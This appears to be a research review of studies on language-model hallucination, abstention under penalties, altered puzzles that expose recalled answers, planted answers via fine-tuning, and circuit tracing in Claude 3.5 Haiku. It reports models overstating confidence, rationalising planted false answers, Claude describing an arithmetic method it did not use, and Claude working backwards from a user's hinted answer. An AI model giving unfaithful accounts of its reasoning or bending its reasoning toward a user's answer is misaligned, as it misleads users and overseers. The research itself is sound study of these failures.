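Open rubrics are most useful if models adjust their caution to the penalty. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, models nearly always abstained more as the threshold rose, but other researchers have found much less adjustment.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models mathematics, medical and science questions and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong.

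Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models how confident they were. Neither the stated confidence nor the abstention rate changed much with the penalty. The researchers then discarded any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models, so the stated confidence contained information that the models had not used. But all ten averages were still negative because the models also overstated their confidence.

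A model may abstain more often without weighing the penalty for a wrong answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models using Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one point. The models were responding to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold. Moon did not test leading commercial models, so these findings don't overturn the SimpleQA results.

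Changing the reward used in training reduces guessing more than describing the reward in a prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. On competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. On logic puzzles, a small model learned to abstain mostly on the hard ones, but with a penalty of 20 it abstained on all of them. Each of these models learned one level of caution. A single model trained to adjust its caution to a penalty given in the prompt did so only weakly.

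### How far the explanation reaches

The theorems apply to calibrated pretrained models, but companies sell models that have been trained further, which can break the calibration the lower bounds depend on. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Kalai and colleagues do not want finished models to stay calibrated in their sense, because a model that abstains whenever it lacks a fact no longer matches the training text. Their argument about finished products therefore depends on the incentives.

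That part has less direct support. Accuracy scoring favours guessing, but the SimpleQA experiment trained no models, so it could not show that benchmark scores had made these four models overconfident. Mohamadi and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence by showing that rewards in training change how often a model guesses. Their results don't show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from developers trying to raise benchmark scores.

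*Paper close reading*, a forum commentary on the preprint's abstract and introduction, also questions whether optimising for benchmarks produces hallucination, since leading companies' models have come to hallucinate less while their benchmark scores kept rising. The preprint reported that DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, despite an instruction to answer only if it knew. The commentator put the same question to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and both said they didn't know. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination has fallen and that many techniques reduce it. They claim only that accuracy-based rankings make these techniques less attractive. This weaker claim is compatible with the decline in hallucination, but it is also harder to test.

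Another possible cause, according to the commentary, is that the people or models grading answers during training can't always spot a plausible falsehood. They may mark an invented answer as correct and reward it, in which case a penalty for wrong answers won't help.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

OpenAI states in its announcement that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu and colleagues (2024) claim to prove the opposite for every computable language model, using a diagonal argument. They list all the models as h₁, h₂, h₃, … and all the possible questions as s₁, s₂, s₃, …, then define the correct answer to each question sᵢ as something other than model hᵢ's answer. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, whatever its design or training data.

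The proof uses correct answers chosen specifically to defeat the models, so it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about birthdays or court cases. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which every model fails on infinitely many inputs, but argues that the failures need not matter in practice. Infinitely many questions can still make up a tiny share of those asked. If the first question comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on, all the questions after the twentieth together come up less than once in a million.

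The two sides disagree about how to count a refusal to answer. OpenAI's preprint describes a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise replies "I don't know". *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) counts a refusal as failing the task. One of its examples is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model is incapable of generating, which no reply could satisfy. If a hallucination is a plausible false statement, a refusal is not one, and OpenAI is right that hallucination can be avoided. But avoiding it by refusing leaves questions unanswered, and the database program leaves nearly all of them unanswered.

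An earlier theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala also depends on its definition of a fact, which according to *Innovation* (2026) is anything that the source of the training documents could contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

Others accept that incentives matter but deny that they are the root cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that mathematical limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, which accuracy scoring then amplifies. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) go further in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only continues patterns of text and has no representation of what it does and doesn't know. It must always produce some continuation, so in their view "I don't know"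 is just another learned phrase, and no reward can teach a model when to use it.

"I don't know" is itself a sequence of tokens, so having to produce tokens does not force a model to guess, and researchers can measure whether it abstains at the right time. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B made fewer errors when it was more confident, with a correlation of −0.97 across groups of answers. Its confidence also predicted which of 1,000 questions it would decline to answer, with an even chance of abstaining at about 39% confidence. Whether or not this confidence counts as self-knowledge, it is a usable signal of the kind that Ackermann and Emanuilov say a transformer cannot have.

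Their evidence is a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and forces it to abstain if a claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. This shows that an outside check can stop hallucinations on subjects the store covers, but it doesn't rule out reducing them through training. Mohamadi and colleagues cut wrong answers by three quarters with no outside check on the finished model.

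## What happens when familiar problems are altered

A model can abstain at the right times without being able to reason. A more direct test of reasoning is to alter a familiar problem so that its correct answer changes, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-known puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Subtracting 1 and adding 2 have the same effect on a number's remainder after division by 3, so the three remainders, which start as 1, 0 and 2, always stay different. If all the chameleons were the same colour,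 two counts would be zero and their remainders would be equal.

If the 13 becomes 15, the 15 purple chameleons can pair off with the 15 yellow ones and all turn maroon, so the answer is yes. A model that still answers "no" seems to be reproducing the solution to the famous version.

A model might also fail a simplified puzzle because it is bad at such puzzles. To rule this out, Malek and colleagues, who had simplified 97 well-known puzzles, moved 64 of the simplified versions to new settings while keeping the same easy logic. One has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. Every model they tested, including reasoning models, did better in the new settings than on the simplified puzzles with the familiar wording. So the models could often do the reasoning, but their memory of the original puzzles interfered.

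### Phantom Recall

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of this kind. They use "phantom recall" to mean confidently reproducing a memorised solution that no longer fits the puzzle. They collected 25 classic riddles and logic puzzles from Wikipedia, puzzle forums and similar sources, including some that ChatGPT wrote and people edited. They then wrote 149 variants by hand, changing the numbers or conditions, usually in ways that made the puzzle much easier. They reworded a variant if a model found a valid answer they hadn't intended, and rewrote 43 open-ended variants to narrow the range of possible answers.

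In one classic puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each sets off along an edge in a random direction. The probability of a collision is 3/4, because the ants avoid each other only if all three go the same way round, which happens in 2 of the 8 equally likely cases. In the altered version, "All the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the probability is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4.

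Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested six commercial models and five small open ones. They describe accuracy on the original puzzles only as near-perfect, so the exact size of each drop is unclear, but scores on the altered puzzles were low enough that the drop was clearly large.

| Model | Altered puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (open) | 49.7% |
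| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% |
| Phi-4 (open) | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (open) | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% |
| InternLM (open) | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B (open) | 22.1% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 got wrong. Writing out a chain of thought probably helped, but it may not explain the whole gap because the models also differ in other ways.

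To see where the answers went wrong, the researchers split 50 chains of thought from the open models into steps and classified each one. About half the steps were sound, and roughly 25–35% reached a wrong conclusion. The most common fault in a step's premises was too little evidence for the conclusion (24–27%), followed by assumptions the puzzle didn't support (21–23%) and distortions of the clues (18–22%). These shares are rough, because the GPT-4o-based classifier matched human judgments only 71% of the time. Some models also wrote far too much. Qwen's wrong answers averaged 51 steps, compared with 5 for Llama's.

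These categories don't separate out final answers that matched the original puzzle's answer, so we can't tell from them how much of the drop came from recall. Some of the drop may have come from misreading. One model wrote that it was interpreting the odd phrase "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction", which would be a sensible way to treat a garbled question but gave the wrong answer here.

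The researchers also tried a stricter prompt that told the model to read the problem twice, solve it step by step and check the answer, and that prohibited memorised solutions and unstated assumptions. The open models' scores rose by 4.7 points (Llama) to 10.1 points (InternLM), and the paper reports an improvement of about 10% for the commercial models. But Qwen, the best of the open models, still got more than 40% of the altered puzzles wrong. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), which used altered elementary-school problems, instead added worked examples to the prompt. These also helped, but a gap of more than 30% remained between the altered problems and the originals.

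### School mathematics with new numbers and useless details

An earlier test used GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. The steps to the answer stay the same, so a model that follows them should score about as well as before. The 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions, though the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied from one set of versions to the next, by around 15 points for Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini.

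Adding an irrelevant detail to a problem caused much larger drops in accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such details reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also did significantly worse. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant detail, helped some weaker models a lot but did little for most of the stronger ones.

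Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from training instead of reasoning formally. The evidence from changed names and numbers has since weakened. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models using statistics that account for differences in question difficulty, and found a significant change in only 8. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them similar. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder for a model whether or not it reasons, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the drop also stopped being significant under each of four other prompt formats.

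Długosz and colleagues did not retest the problems with irrelevant details, so that larger effect stands. But it is poor evidence that the models recall answers, because 185, the wrong answer to the kiwi problem, is not the answer to a well-known version of it. The models seem to have learned that the numbers in a school problem should be used.

### Larger versions of the same puzzle

Another way to alter a puzzle is to make it bigger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported paper from Apple, did this with four puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river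 in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As they neared the point of failure, they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

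Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. This contrast is the most direct evidence of recall in Shojaee and colleagues' results. They suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so few may have appeared in the models' training data.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet Apple's researchers had marked models as failing these puzzles. That objection is correct, and the researchers dropped the unsolvable puzzles in a revised version. They replied that most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable. However, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025)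 found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with such small puzzles. The model also solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. A full list of moves takes about 10 tokens per move, so 12 disks need 10 × (2¹² − 1) = 40,950 tokens. Thirteen disks need 81,910, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit of the Claude and DeepSeek models, but eight need only about 2,550. Lawsen accepts that the failures came well before the limit and argues that models cut their answers short to avoid writing out a long list. This can't be the main explanation, because in the eight-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail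 around eight disks.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though the number of trials was small. So the models could produce a correct method, but they may have recalled it, since programs for this puzzle are common teaching examples.

A model with the right method can still fail through occasional slips. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 73% for five disks (31 moves) but 8% for eight (255 moves). *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on a Tower of Hanoi with randomly labelled disks, so that memorised lists of moves would be useless. Accuracy fell with length in the same way, and the curve fitted an accumulation of small random errors. Such errors don't explain the shorter chains of thought. But *Solving a Million-Step LLM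 Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The collapse in Apple's experiments therefore shows that the models were unreliable over long sequences, not that they were unable to reason.

### What remains of the effect in 2026

Newer models still make the mistake that Phantom Recall describes. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no special explanation. They put both versions of every riddle to nine models, ten times each, and to 100 people, who each answered six items. They also gave the models the first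 40% of each original riddle and checked how often they could continue it almost word for word.

| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |
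| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. We would expect this if memory of the original interferes. But Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the altered ones right, so a model can memorise a riddle without relying on that memory to answer an altered version.

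All nine models ran without a thinking mode, which may have made the effect larger. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models with no active chain of thought did worst across the altered probability problems. One problem changed the Monty Hall puzzle, about whether to switch doors on a game show, so that the right answer was to stay. Several models still gave the classic answer, "switch". But *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found that even o3 and other reasoning models sometimes overrode the stated conditions of altered competition problems and followed the familiar solution.

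These tests don't include the strongest models of late 2026. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles written by people, and GPT-6.1 did best, solving 74.8%. The puzzles are not altered versions of famous ones, so this score can't show whether the effect persists. The benchmark offers another check on recall, because 254 of its puzzles appeared online after GPT-6.1's training data ended.

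### What a drop proves

A lower score on altered problems is good evidence of recall when the model's wrong answer matches the answer to the original problem and the model can solve the same problem in an unfamiliar setting. Few studies check both. Without those checks, a study can't rule out that the model misread the question, made a mistake in a long calculation or was distracted.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) gives a clear case of distraction. It asked seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to get a car cleaned. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but six preferred "walk". When the researchers hid or changed the distance, every model moved towards "drive". The models gave more weight to the short distance than to the unstated need to bring the car, which can be explained without assuming they had memorised a puzzle.

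An answer that does not follow from the question isn't proof of memorisation either. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removed clues from 53 puzzles of the UK Linguistics Olympiad and found that models gave answers that could not be derived from the clues that remained. The models may have memorised the published solutions, but the paper notes that they could also have filled the gaps with patterns from widely used languages. Experiments that edit a model's internal activity or its written steps can distinguish such causes more directly.

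o3 solved about 60% of the Phantom Recall variants, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86% of the altered riddles. A model that could only repeat stored answers should fail nearly every problem whose answer has changed. Many of these problems are very easy, so solving them takes little reasoning. But the results fit a model that sometimes works out an answer and sometimes repeats a familiar one much better than they fit a model that only retrieves.

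### Whether people make the same mistake

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a schoolchild who understood arithmetic would not be confused by a change of names, but they did not test any children. The people in Fascendini and colleagues' study did much better on the altered riddles than on the originals. They looked for a trick in only about 12% of the altered riddles, compared with about half for the models. People's typical mistake was to take a genuine riddle literally.

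The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, while most of the models had probably seen many of the riddles in training. The study therefore can't show whether someone who remembers that Friday is the horse would give the same answer when the cowboy leaves on Monday. But Fascendini and colleagues cite research showing that children often overuse a newly learned strategy before they learn when it applies, so misapplying a familiar method is not unique to language models.

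## Tracing whether an answer came from reasoning or from recall

Altered puzzles can expose recall only when the stored answer is wrong for the new version. When recall and reasoning would lead to the same answer, researchers have to interfere with one of them and observe the effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with reasoning models in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, changing what a model had written in some tests and what it had stored in others. They use "retrieval" to mean recall from the weights, since the models had no documents to search.

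### Two ways to interfere with an answer

Wang and colleagues interfered with a model's reasoning by adding a misleading cue to the chain of thought it had written. If the model had correctly answered A to a multiple-choice question, for example, the cue might be "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'". They then had the model finish its answer from the altered text.

To interfere with recall, the researchers planted a wrong answer in the model's weights by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples) until it associated that question with, say, C. The model then wrote a new chain of thought and answered. Since the question itself hadn't changed, an answer of C probably came from the planted association.

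The researchers then combined both methods by giving the fine-tuned model its original chain of thought with a cue added. The cue and the planted answer agreed in one version of the test and conflicted in the other. When they conflicted, for example when the cue pointed to B and the planted answer was C, the model's final answer showed which had more influence.

Let y′ be the model's answer after the interference, y_r the answer in the cue and y_t the planted answer. The paper reports three rates:

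- Cue success rate (R-PSR in the paper) = share of questions where y′ = y_r
- Planted-answer success rate (T-PSR) = share where y′ = y_t
- Post-hoc explanation rate (PER) = share where y′ = y_t and the chain of thought also concludes that y_t is right

Wang and colleagues used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from abstract algebra to world religions; ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 11 open-weight models had about 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Five were distilled, meaning that developers had trained them to imitate the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They class the other six, from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, as trained by reinforcement learning.

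### Both routes affect the answer

Both kinds of interference changed some answers in every setting. To check whether this happened only with multiple choice, the researchers repeated the tests on four models with 400 open-ended questions that had short, checkable answers, and found similar effects. The table shows the share of these questions on which each model gave the wrong answer the researchers were trying to induce.

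| | Cue alone | Planted answer alone | Both, same answer | In conflict: cue wins | In conflict: planted answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B (distilled) | 56.3% | 32.0% | 65.2% | 45.8% | 18.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B (distilled) | 64.2% | 29.2% | 77.2% | 12.1% | 55.2% |
| Phi4-mini (reinforcement) | 35.2% | 9.5% | 43.1% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (reinforcement) | 17.9% | 14.5% | 34.0% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

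When the cue and the planted answer agreed, they misled every model more often than either did alone. Wang and colleagues call this a synergy, but the rates would be nearly the same if the two acted independently. Qwen3-8B would then be misled 1 − (1 − 0.179)(1 − 0.145), or 30%, of the time, against the 34% observed. R1-Llama-8B would be misled 70% of the time, more than the 65% observed. The figures are good evidence that both routes matter, but not that they reinforce each other.

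Both success rates were lower in mathematics and logic than in other subjects. The fine-tuning had worked there too. When the researchers asked for an answer without a chain of thought, the model gave the planted answer to 97.5% of these questions, the highest share for any MMLU subject group. So when the model wrote out its steps and then gave the right answer, the steps had probably overridden the planted one.

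The researchers also stopped the chain of thought after each step and measured how probable each answer was. In some cases the planted answer was more probable at first, but its lead over the correct one steadily shrank. In others it remained more probable throughout, whatever the model wrote. When the answer changed as the steps accumulated, it probably depended on them.

Larger models resisted both kinds of interference better than smaller ones. Distilled models resisted less well than reinforcement-trained ones and more often wrote a justification for the planted answer. For instance, R1-Qwen-7B originally placed the Krebs cycle, a stage of cellular respiration, correctly in the mitochondrial matrix. After the researchers planted "intermembrane space" as the answer, the model wrote several paragraphs arguing for that location, wrote that it would double-check, and confirmed the wrong answer.

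Wang and colleagues looked for where the planted answer takes effect in R1-Llama-8B by examining its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. The heads that best predicted which answer the model would give were in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the activity of the top 5% with activity from the model before fine-tuning, the model gave its original answer again in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% when they did the same with randomly chosen heads. They conclude that these heads control the competition between reasoning and recall. A simpler possibility is that the heads just carry the planted answer, since planting it is what made the two versions of the model differ.

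### What the interference measures

A model that switches to B because an expert supposedly recommends it may be deferring to authority rather than reasoning. Moving the cue from the end of the chain to the beginning made little difference. For R1-Llama-8B, the cue succeeded 60.2% of the time at the beginning and 66.5% at the end. The models therefore weren't just repeating the last thing in the text, but they could still have been deferring to the expert, since deference would work from either position.

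The paper also treats a successful cue as evidence that the chain of thought influences the answer, and a low cue success rate as a sign of strong reasoning. Each interpretation makes sense alone, but together they mean the rate can't measure how much a model reasons. A better test would be to change a number in the middle of a calculation and check whether the result changes to match.

The planted answers are artificial too. Wang and colleagues found that planting wrong answers in mathematics and logic barely changed accuracy in other subjects. In the same check, the model before fine-tuning got 26.1% of the questions right without a chain of thought, about the same as guessing among four options, and 71.3% with one. Fine-tuning therefore gave it a far stronger immediate answer than it normally had. The experiments show that recall can override reasoning, but not how often it does so in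 ordinary use.

An immediate answer needn't come from memory. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* found that models sometimes solved school mathematics problems with no written steps. The models could have memorised the solutions or worked them out internally.

It is also unclear whether the fine-tuning planted a fact or only a response to particular wording. The paper reports that planted answers persisted when another model paraphrased the questions. But in every subject, the figures for paraphrased questions are identical to those for the original wording, and most are impossible for the samples of 50 the paper describes (97.5% of 50 is 48.75, not a whole number). The paraphrase figures may be a copying error.

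The post-hoc explanation rate has a different weakness. Wang and colleagues treat a chain that supports the planted answer as a justification made up after the model had settled on that answer. But fine-tuning may have changed what the model recalls about the Krebs cycle, in which case it could have reasoned to the answer from a false premise. Distilled models also gave the planted answer more often, which could by itself raise their explanation rate.

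Recall also operates inside the chain of thought, so interfering with the chain doesn't isolate reasoning. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo 2, whose training text is public and searchable. For each token in a faulty step, the study compared the model's 20 most probable choices with how often each choice followed the preceding words in the training text. A strong correlation suggests that the model was continuing a familiar phrase. One question asked how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list. The correct answer was six, but the model wrote "appearing 5 times", and "appearing 5" is common in the training text.

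Familiar phrases of this kind were the strongest influence on up to 67% of the wrong tokens. This correlation doesn't prove that the phrases caused the errors, but writing out steps did sometimes lower accuracy. When asked to capitalise well-known book titles, OLMo 2 was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and only 26.7% of the time with a chain of thought. On the unusual task of capitalising the first letter of the last word, writing out steps raised accuracy slightly, from 47.8% to 53.1%.

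### Training a model to forget its answers

If recall competes with reasoning, it may also interfere with the training meant to improve reasoning. The usual reward depends only on the final answer. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the model writes eight responses to each question and gets 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.5 if there is no recognisable answer. Training then strengthens each response according to its advantage:

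advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A correct answer gets the same reward whether the model recalled it or worked it out, and a recalled one also raises the average. If right responses score 1, wrong ones score −1, and two of eight are right, the average is −0.5 and each right response is 1.5 points above it. If six are right, the average is 0.5 and each right response is 0.5 points above it. The standard deviation is the same in both cases, so a response that reached the answer by reasoning gets a third as much credit when six are right as when two are, even if the other right responses came from recall.

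Their remedy, forgetting-augmented reinforcement learning (FARL), adds an unlearning step after each update to make the model less likely to produce the stored answer straight after the question. The reward still encourages the model to reach that answer through a chain of thought. They trained two distilled models on 1,353 mathematics and logic questions and repeated the conflict test.

| | Cue wins | Planted answer wins | Accuracy, mathematics and logic | Accuracy, other subjects |
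|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, original | 37.8% | 38.1% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| with reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 26.2% | 86.9% | 74.5% |
| with FARL | 19.7% | 23.4% | 89.1% | 75.7% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, original | 76.2% | 5.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| with reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 23.1% | 93.2% | 71.2% |
| with FARL | 29.5% | 20.1% | 92.4% | 72.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 22.8% is relative to R1-Llama-8B's original accuracy and equals 16.6 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 14.4 of those points. On R1-Qwen-7B, FARL did slightly worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in mathematics and logic. Its advantage in other subjects was 1.2 points for both models, so forgetting seems to add little. The paper also says FARL cut R1-Qwen-7B's overall rate of being misled by 60.4%, but the rate fell from 82.1% to 49.6%, which is a cut of 39.6%.

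These results are a fairer test of reinforcement learning than the comparison between model families, which differ in much more than their training method. The results are mixed. Reinforcement learning made planted answers less successful in R1-Llama-8B but almost four times as successful in R1-Qwen-7B, perhaps because R1-Qwen-7B then followed the cue less often. How often a model follows the cue also depends on the questions. Before this training, R1-Qwen-7B followed it in 76.2% of the conflicts here, but in only 12.1% of those on the open-ended questions.

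### Following the steps inside Claude

Circuit tracing starts from what a finished model does with an ordinary prompt, so researchers don't have to plant anything. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. The researchers train a replacement model that uses "features" to imitate part of the original model's internal activity. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the end of a sentence. The replacement for Claude had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features influence each other and the answer. The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it,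 they suppress or strengthen the same features in Claude itself.

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to change Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento, and they also suppressed other parts of the route. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, Claude named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so one answer can come partly from a stored association and partly from two connected steps. Those steps use recalled facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, so reasoning here consists of combining what the model recalls.

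Mental arithmetic works similarly. When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another set works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. The second set amounts to a memorised addition table for single digits.

Claude also uses the table when the text doesn't ask for a sum. The "6 plus 9" feature was active when Claude was about to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers substituted a feature for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. A stored reply to "36 + 59" would not help Claude date a journal volume, so this part of the calculation carries over to new problems.

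When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had used it, so its explanation was no guide to how it had found the answer. They suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately.

Tracing can also provide the evidence that the post-hoc explanation rate lacks. In one test, Claude had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer as 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. It gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this figure by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's steps changed to reach the new one. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, Claude found the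 correct root whatever the user suggested.

### Familiar names and invented answers

The same study found features that affect whether Claude answers a question at all. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replies that it can't find a definitive record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. For Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress these default features, and Claude answers "basketball". When the researchers activated the "known" features for Batkin, Claude named a sport, which according to Anthropic was quite consistently chess.

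Claude sometimes gives a false answer without any interference from researchers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, presumably because Claude recognised the name, and they weakened the features that would have led it to decline. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

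This explains one hallucination as Claude recognising the person but being unable to recall the fact. It also counts against Ackermann and Emanuilov's view that a transformer has no representation of what it does and doesn't know, although the representation here is crude. The explanation is incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the researchers often had to push features well beyond their normal levels to get an effect.

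### How far circuit tracing reaches

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published selected successes. Even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. They don't explain why the model's attention goes where it does, so they can't show why Claude used the user's hint in the cosine problem. Anthropic also reported that a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours to analyse, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers. The examples show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes combines facts or works backwards from a hint, but not how often.

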